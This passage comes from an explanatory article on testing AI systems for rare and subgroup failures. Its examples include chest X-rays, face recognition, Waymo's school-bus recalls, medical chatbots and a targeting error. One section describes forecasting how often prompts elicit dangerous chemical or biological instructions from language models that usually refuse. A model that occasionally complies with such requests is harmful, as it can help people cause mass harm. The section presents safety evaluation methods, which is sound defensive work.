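A search through 71,433 images could turn up an odd subset by chance, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. On the images that models got wrong most often, the correlation was close to zero, so the subset found by the search was not just a collection of hard or mislabelled cases. The researchers also measured the final correlations on models not used in the search, but they did not test the subset on new patients.

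MIT's own article on the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis), claims somewhat more than the numbers show. In it, the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The article applies this to patients at a second hospital, although the training data came from several sources. A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency among 1,800 models. It does not prove that the best model came last or show how many points of accuracy the patients lost.

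The affected share varied widely between data sets, from 6% for a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches to about half for online comments and 75% for the chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the earlier version of their abstract that the reassuring correlation "is often" a product of averaging, but in the published version they say only that it "can be". In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) offer one possible mechanism, showing that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

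A hospital would struggle to recognise the affected patients from its records, because the subset differed only moderately from the whole collection in patients' sex and race and in how many had medical devices. Similarly, 68% of its X-rays were labelled with less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall.

Miller's result therefore remains a reasonable guide to which model will have the better average score. But it is a poor reason to skip checking the subgroups, because a model with the better average can still do worse on most of the cases.

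### Face recognition, from Gender Shades to NIST

The best-known subgroup audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested three commercial programs that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These results describe software from 2018 or earlier, and they measure errors in guessing a person's sex, not in identifying individuals.

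The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two pictures of one person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, compares false matches across 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets each program's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the false match rates of the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

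False non-matches and false matches have different causes. Poor lighting, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person, can raise false non-matches for some groups, so better photography helps. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, for instance because the training data contained too few people from one group.

A high false-match rate does more harm when a program searches a large collection. If the program compares a face with 10,000 others and makes 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, each search produces 0.3 false matches on average. If the rate is ten times as high for one group, and all the photographs are of people from that group, the average is 3.

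Not every program has large differences between groups. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that the most equitable programs for searching a collection were also among the most accurate. In slides with data up to 2026, NIST reports "broad durable gains" and warns against continuing to use old programs. Those gains are in false non-matches, so they don't show that group differences in false matches have disappeared.

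A buyer therefore needs the figures for the exact program and version on offer. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters until regulators banned it from doing so for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the regulators noted higher false-alarm rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

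### How to search for hidden failures

#### Score the subgroups

One of the three ways to find subgroups that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe is for an expert to list them in advance and label the test images accordingly, but this misses any that nobody thought of. Another is to study the model's errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the missing drains. The invented school could do this in an afternoon, because the company's test produced only 50 misses and 10 false alarms.

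A program can also sort the cases into clusters of similar images and compare their error rates. This worked for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed to separate the known subgroups on X-rays of bones and joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods struggle because training encourages a model to ignore differences in how an image was made, so clusters based on the model's own features may not preserve those differences.

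Scoring by recorded attributes, such as age or hospital, is easier, and every buyer should ask for it. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to recorded attributes.

#### Change one feature at a time

Comparing subgroups shows where a model fails, but the subgroups may differ in several ways at once. To find the cause, a tester can change one feature and keep the rest the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

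Suppose the school suspects that most of the company's actors wore dark hoods. A teacher could stand in 100 places around the building holding a phone, first in a light jumper and then in a dark hood. If the software raises 1 alarm for the jumper and 15 for the hood, the hood is probably causing the extra alarms. A third round in a blue jumper would serve as a control, like the random patches, in case any change of clothes raises more alarms. The teacher should then repeat the test with a replica gun, after warning the police, because a model that relies on hoods may also miss a gun held by someone without a hood.

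#### Compare several seeds

The school cannot retrain the model, but it can ask the company to retrain it with different random seeds. Five such copies might all have a recall of about 95% on the full test, while their recall on guns held low ranges from 55% to 80% (invented figures). The company's training method would then leave recall on guns held low to chance.

The company could sell the copy that did best on guns held low, but it would have to measure that copy again on new images, because the best of five scores is usually a little too high. Each time the company retrains its model, the new version may handle such cases differently, so the school should repeat the stress tests even if the advertised score hasn't changed.

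In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) advise developers to write down the stress tests for any system meant for real use. They expect the list to need revision as the requirements and the world change.

#### Allow for chance

As in the jelly-bean cartoon, one of many subgroups is likely to look bad by luck. Suppose the model is equally good on 20 separate subgroups, and the tester flags any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false finding is:

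1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of subgroups. With 20 subgroups, a tester would flag only results that chance would produce less than 0.25% of the time, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding below 5%.

Another method is to shuffle the subgroup labels at random many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. The copies seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than on others. For three of the four types tested, shuffled labels often produced as much variation as the real ones. For the fourth, they did so only 3% of the time. This result is less convincing than it would be alone, because four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one like it by luck. The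 team calls its finding exploratory.

A strict correction can also hide a real failure, especially in a small subgroup, where the score is already uncertain. If the model seems to miss guns held low but the result does not meet the 0.25% threshold, the school should ask for new images of guns held low and test only that suspicion on them. The ordinary 5% threshold is enough for a single test.

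## How much testing a rare failure needs

A subgroup can be so small that a model makes no mistakes on it. Suppose only 10 of the invented company's 1,000 gun images show a revolver, and the model finds all 10. Its measured miss rate for revolvers is zero, but 10 images are too few to show that the true rate is low.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true chance that the model misses a revolver. If the n test images are independent, the chance that it finds every revolver is:

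P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 10, p is 26%. A model that misses one revolver in four would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, so this test can't rule such a model out.

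Larger tests allow a simpler formula. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The limit for 1,000 trials is far tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points because it uses the fact that nothing went wrong.

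Half the school's alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 105,000. To demonstrate that rate, the company would need to test about 315,000 harmless images with no false alarms. The school's cameras produce that many images in 11 weeks, but the images represent far fewer independent cases. If the ten revolver images all come from one video clip, they may amount to a single case, and for n = 1 the formula gives an upper limit of 95%.

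If a test finds failures, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. A developer who repairs the model after a failure cannot count the successes from before the repair, because the repaired model may have new faults. Strictly, the count has to restart after every software update for the same reason.

### One failure in a million

A service with 100 million uses a day and a failure rate of one in a million will fail about 100 times a day. Its testers could easily have seen no failures. If p is the failure rate, the chance that a test of n uses contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this service, that chance is 0.1% with a thousand uses and 63% with a million. It reaches 95% at three million, as the rule of three predicts.

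If the invented company sold its software to 5,000 schools, each with a million images a year, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 5,000 times a year. An average school would see it about once a year and might dismiss it as a fluke. Only someone who collected reports from many schools would notice a pattern.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse:

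3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

If one death occurred during testing, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if they had the same death rate as human drivers. The relative margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not supply this evidence before the cars went on sale.

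Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven almost the distance in the 2016 estimate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so it got most of it after deciding to release the cars.

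Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with only 3 crashes, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

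These results depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes a benchmark built from police reports and matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also adjusts the human injury figures by 32%, because people do not report every minor crash.

Outside researchers have found similar reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate for Waymo's cars was 68% lower than for human drivers. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that such studies compare new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers, so the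 results may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a 2024 analysis of insurance claims that bears on this objection. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for drivers in general, and still 90% lower than for people in recent cars with driver assistance.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
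|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

The rows share many of the same miles, so they are not independent confirmations. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has held steady as the fleet has grown.

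The results behind the average vary by place and kind of crash. Clubic reports that in Austin, Texas, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though a difference that small could be due to chance. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

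### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. The failures described in its safety recall caused no collisions, so they left no trace in the crash comparisons. (A safety recall obliges a manufacturer to repair a defect, and has nothing to do with recall as a measure of a classifier.)

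In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars after a single media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how one of the cars stopped in Atlanta, then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to pupils who were getting off. By then, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Based on that mileage and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

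Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature moved its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour under the previous software, so a clean record from before August gave little assurance that the new release was safe.

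| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that changes the predictions |
| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo later links to the release |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a safety recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a loading bus in Austin despite the fix |
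| November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix worked |

Counts of the incidents vary. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations from 25 September to 14 November. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had recorded 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the fix, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

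Whether the failure looks rare depends on whether it is counted per mile or per encounter with a school bus. Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which its cars received the 12 citations, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 a week, that is one citation per 1,200 encounters, and any violations that no camera recorded would make the true rate higher. To show that a new release fails less often than that, Waymo would need about 3,500 encounters in a row without a violation. The fleet would reach that number within two weeks of ordinary driving, but with real children getting on and off the buses.

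The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. Human drivers also break this rule, but a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

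In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. If the cars met 2,000 school buses a week for 20 school weeks without a citation, the rule of three puts the citation rate below about 1 in 13,000 encounters. That would be a large improvement if the software stayed the same and police learned of the violations.

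Buses are one of several unusual situations that have led to recalls. NHTSA describes another fault that let cars slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports others involving closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. His criticism doesn't refute the crash figures. A city could reasonably accept that the cars prevent injuries overall and still keep them away from school buses until Waymo solves the problem.

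### Forecasting a language model's rare outputs

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. It may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. A test that records one answer per prompt would probably count that prompt as safe.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to get more information from each prompt. The paper estimates the prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones. Another is to pick one specific harmful answer and calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. This needs only one pass through the model, but it misses every other wording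 of the same harmful answer.

The team then extrapolates from the worst prompts in the test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest, and plots them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts an approximately straight line for many distributions. The team fits the line and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

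An invented test of 1,000 prompts shows the arithmetic, with two points standing in for the ten. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. Making the prompts ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by 3/4. A straight line on the team's scale means that this continues:

| Worst prompt among | Elicitation probability (invented) |
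|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ ≈ 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ ≈ 2% |

The developer would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts, though no prompt in the test did so more often than about once in 1,000.

Many small risks can also add up. If users send n prompts and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

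1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, this is 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked the forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

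The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's method.

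Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts a day. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers who see a request fail will try something else, which breaks that assumption. The line is based on only ten prompts, so another sample from the same source could give a noticeably different forecast.

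### Getting by with fewer trials

Extrapolation lets developers run fewer real trials by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. Other ways to reduce the number of real trials each require their own assumption.

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous traffic without endangering anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, a self-driving program, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

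That figure applies to real roads only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. A planner might crash because it is bad or because the simulated drivers do things real drivers don't. The researchers also gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test could not reveal an error like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman in the road.

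#### Deliberately hard cases

A tester can stage the rare situation. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 1,000 miles (an invented figure), 3,000 staged encounters replace three million miles of ordinary driving.

However, testers must know which situations to stage. Waymo's cars drove on when the software calculated that they were blocking the bus, so a test with the car parked well clear of the bus might have missed the failure. Testers also can't calculate an overall failure rate from staged tests unless they know how often each situation occurs in real use.

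A program can search for hard cases by changing the inputs to a machine-learning system until the system fails. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones if it searches the wrong inputs.

#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester chooses difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then weights each failure to correct for this. The weight is the case's share in use divided by its share in the test.

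Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless images at the school shows an umbrella, and the model raises false alarms on 5% of those images and no others. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.005%. A test of 2,000 ordinary harmless images would contain about two umbrellas and probably produce no false alarms. If the school instead tests 1,000 umbrella images and 1,000 others, it can expect 50 false alarms. Each is weighted by the umbrella images' share of harmless images at the school divided by their share of the test, which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated rate is therefore 50 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.005%, which matches the overall rate.

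The estimate depends on the assumed share of images that show an umbrella. If that share is actually one in 250, the true rate is four times as high. The other 1,000 images are a bigger problem. They produced no false alarms, but by the rule of three, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Since they represent 99.9% of what the cameras record, the overall false-alarm rate could be 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling saves trials only when the tester already has good reason to believe the ordinary cases are safe.

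#### Keeping the system out of untested situations

A developer can also restrict where and when the system operates. After the standing-water fault, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a repair, and in November 2026 it stopped driving on freeways. Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. That restriction is easy to enforce because school hours are known in advance, but a weather limit works only if someone recognises the flood risk before the car reaches the water.

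## Testing the model together with its users and their records

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading because a remote assistant made a mistake, which no test of the car's cameras would have counted. Most systems also depend on people. Someone points the camera or types the question, someone else reads the output and decides what to do, and both may rely on records that a third person keeps. A buyer who knows only the model's score doesn't know how often the model, people and records together produce the right result.

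### When people stop checking

Automation bias, which the Patriot crews' training encouraged, can cause false alarms as well as misses. A clerk may call the police about an umbrella only because the software flagged it, or may stop watching the screens and miss a gun that the software didn't flag.

Let r be the model's recall, a the share of its correct alarms that staff act on, and u the share of the model's misses that staff notice for themselves. Then:

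recall of the whole system = r × a + (1 − r) × u

Suppose staff at the invented school notice 75% of guns when they watch the screens without software. The model finds 95% of all guns but only 69% of those held low against a leg.

| What the staff do (invented) | All guns found | Guns held low found |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the screens, with no software | 75% | 75% |
| Act on 98% of correct alarms and keep watching | 97% | 91% |
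| Act on 98% of correct alarms but stop watching | 93% | 68% |
| Ignore half the correct alarms and stop watching | 48% | 35% |

If staff stop watching, the school finds more guns on average than it did without the software, but fewer of the guns that people hold low. The last row describes staff who have had about 56 false alarms a day for months and no longer take them seriously. All three rows that include a model use the same one. The second row is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that people notice the guns the model misses as easily as any others.

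The company's 2,000 test images contain no information about a or u. Someone has to measure them by watching people use the software.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. In laboratory tests it was more than 90% accurate, about as good as a specialist. Thai clinics had been sending such photographs to specialists and waiting weeks for results, which the model could give within minutes.

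Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Pupils shrink in bright light, which makes the back of the eye hard to photograph, and only two of the 11 clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The developers had also set a strict quality limit for patients' safety, so the system rejected slightly blurred images even when it could have made a confident prediction. Nurses could read some of the rejected images.

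Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey and a day off work. Nurses retook photographs and tried to edit rejected ones. Some nurses, expecting needless referrals, discouraged patients from taking part. Internet problems also slowed screening. At one clinic, an image could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened in a day from 200 to 100.

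A confusion matrix counts only the cases that the model decides, so it leaves out rejected images. Suppose the model finds 90% of diseased eyes in the images it accepts and rejects the images of 21% of patients. If none of those patients ever reaches a specialist, the clinic finds 0.79 × 90%, or 71%, of the disease. If all of them do and the specialist misses nothing, the clinic finds 92%. In a real clinic, the figure depends partly on how bus fares and working hours affect patients' ability to see the specialist.

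Google's researchers remedied this without a better model. They changed the procedure so that a specialist looked at a rejected image, together with the patient's records, before anyone had to travel.

### Medical advice from a language model

The Thai nurses knew what kind of photograph the model needed, but people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide for themselves what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters.

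Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

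| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

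The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. If about a third of the responses from people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

Information was lost in both directions between the users and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

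Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to identify it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human users did not reliably predict these failures. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on medical exam questions than they did with people on the same topics, but the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models playing patients. The tested models did better with these simulated patients than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

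The study tested GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The volunteers were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain may describe it differently.

#### Where the 61 points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this trial to divide the fall from 95% to 34% into parts. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The researchers dropped this benchmark's three assumptions one at a time: that a doctor writes the question, that one message contains all the information, and that the model's answer is the final decision.

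| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message from a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The drop from 83% to 64% is surprising because a conversation lets a patient add facts. In a few of the conversations Bean's team read, the model either started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the person gave more details, or gave too much weight to a single unimportant phrase.

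Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the loss to failed "task assumptions", which developers can check by collecting real conversations. They attribute the other 30 to "outcome assumptions" about what people do with the answer. No benchmark can measure these, because it contains no patients making decisions. The 30 points were calculated by subtraction, so they also include the effect of any other difference between the benchmark and the trial. The order in which Raman and colleagues drop the two task assumptions affects how the 31 points divide between the two, but not the total. They caution that the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

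In one example, people liked a system that didn't help. Health workers using a language model reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and thought the resulting notes were better. But they became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

### An Army test in which people and AI did better together

Adding people doesn't always lower the score. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-assisted targeting for the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, cited a recent test while discussing the lessons of an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. In the test, software searched satellite images for targets and analysts checked what it found.

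| Who searched the images | Result |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 44% |
| People alone | about 85% |
| People whom the AI told where to look | over 95% |

The time needed fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour, because the analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres themselves.

The magazine calls the 44% and 85% "precision", but neither it nor O'Callaghan defines the term or gives the number of targets. If the figures were recall (the share of real targets found) and the analysts checked only what the software flagged, the two together could not have found more than 44%. So either the analysts also looked elsewhere, or the percentages are the share of reported targets that were real. In the second case, the analysts could have raised precision by discarding false alarms, but the figures don't show how many targets the software and the analysts both missed.

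The result is still plausible, and the division of work may explain why it differs from the medical trial's. The software did the tedious searching, and trained analysts could look at each picture and judge whether it showed a target. Bean's volunteers had to supply the facts themselves and couldn't tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one. But having expert users doesn't guarantee better results. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed only slightly better with a language model than without one. In both studies, the AI did better alone than with the doctors.

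An analyst who checks an image can catch only the mistakes visible in it. Satellite images can show that a building stands at certain coordinates, but analysts often depend on a written record to learn who uses the building.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials who took part in it told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

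The same article puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. AP gives the Iranian state media's toll as 168 total, but Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as 168 children and 14 adults.

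The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. United Nations investigators said that month that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime.

#### An old record and a note that nobody saw

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate entrance three years later. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings were visible from above. The US target database still listed the site as a military facility. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that US Central Command,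 which ran the campaign, had worked out the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. A US official told AP that the people who prepared the targets did not know that the building was a school.

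#### Warnings, haste and successive reviews

The system contained a safeguard against old information. Cohen's sources say that databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the target-development platform and included a call for staff to verify the information again.

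US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large opening attack had left little time to check them. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff had needed hours in past conflicts to prepare lists of proposed targets. They now did much of that work in several minutes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve over 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had three days, a single team working round the clock could have spent about four minutes on each.

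The Minab site then passed through the usual reviews, which can involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Other checks may never have taken place:

- Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of it reviewed the site. It is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts.
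- An optional procedure, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started it.
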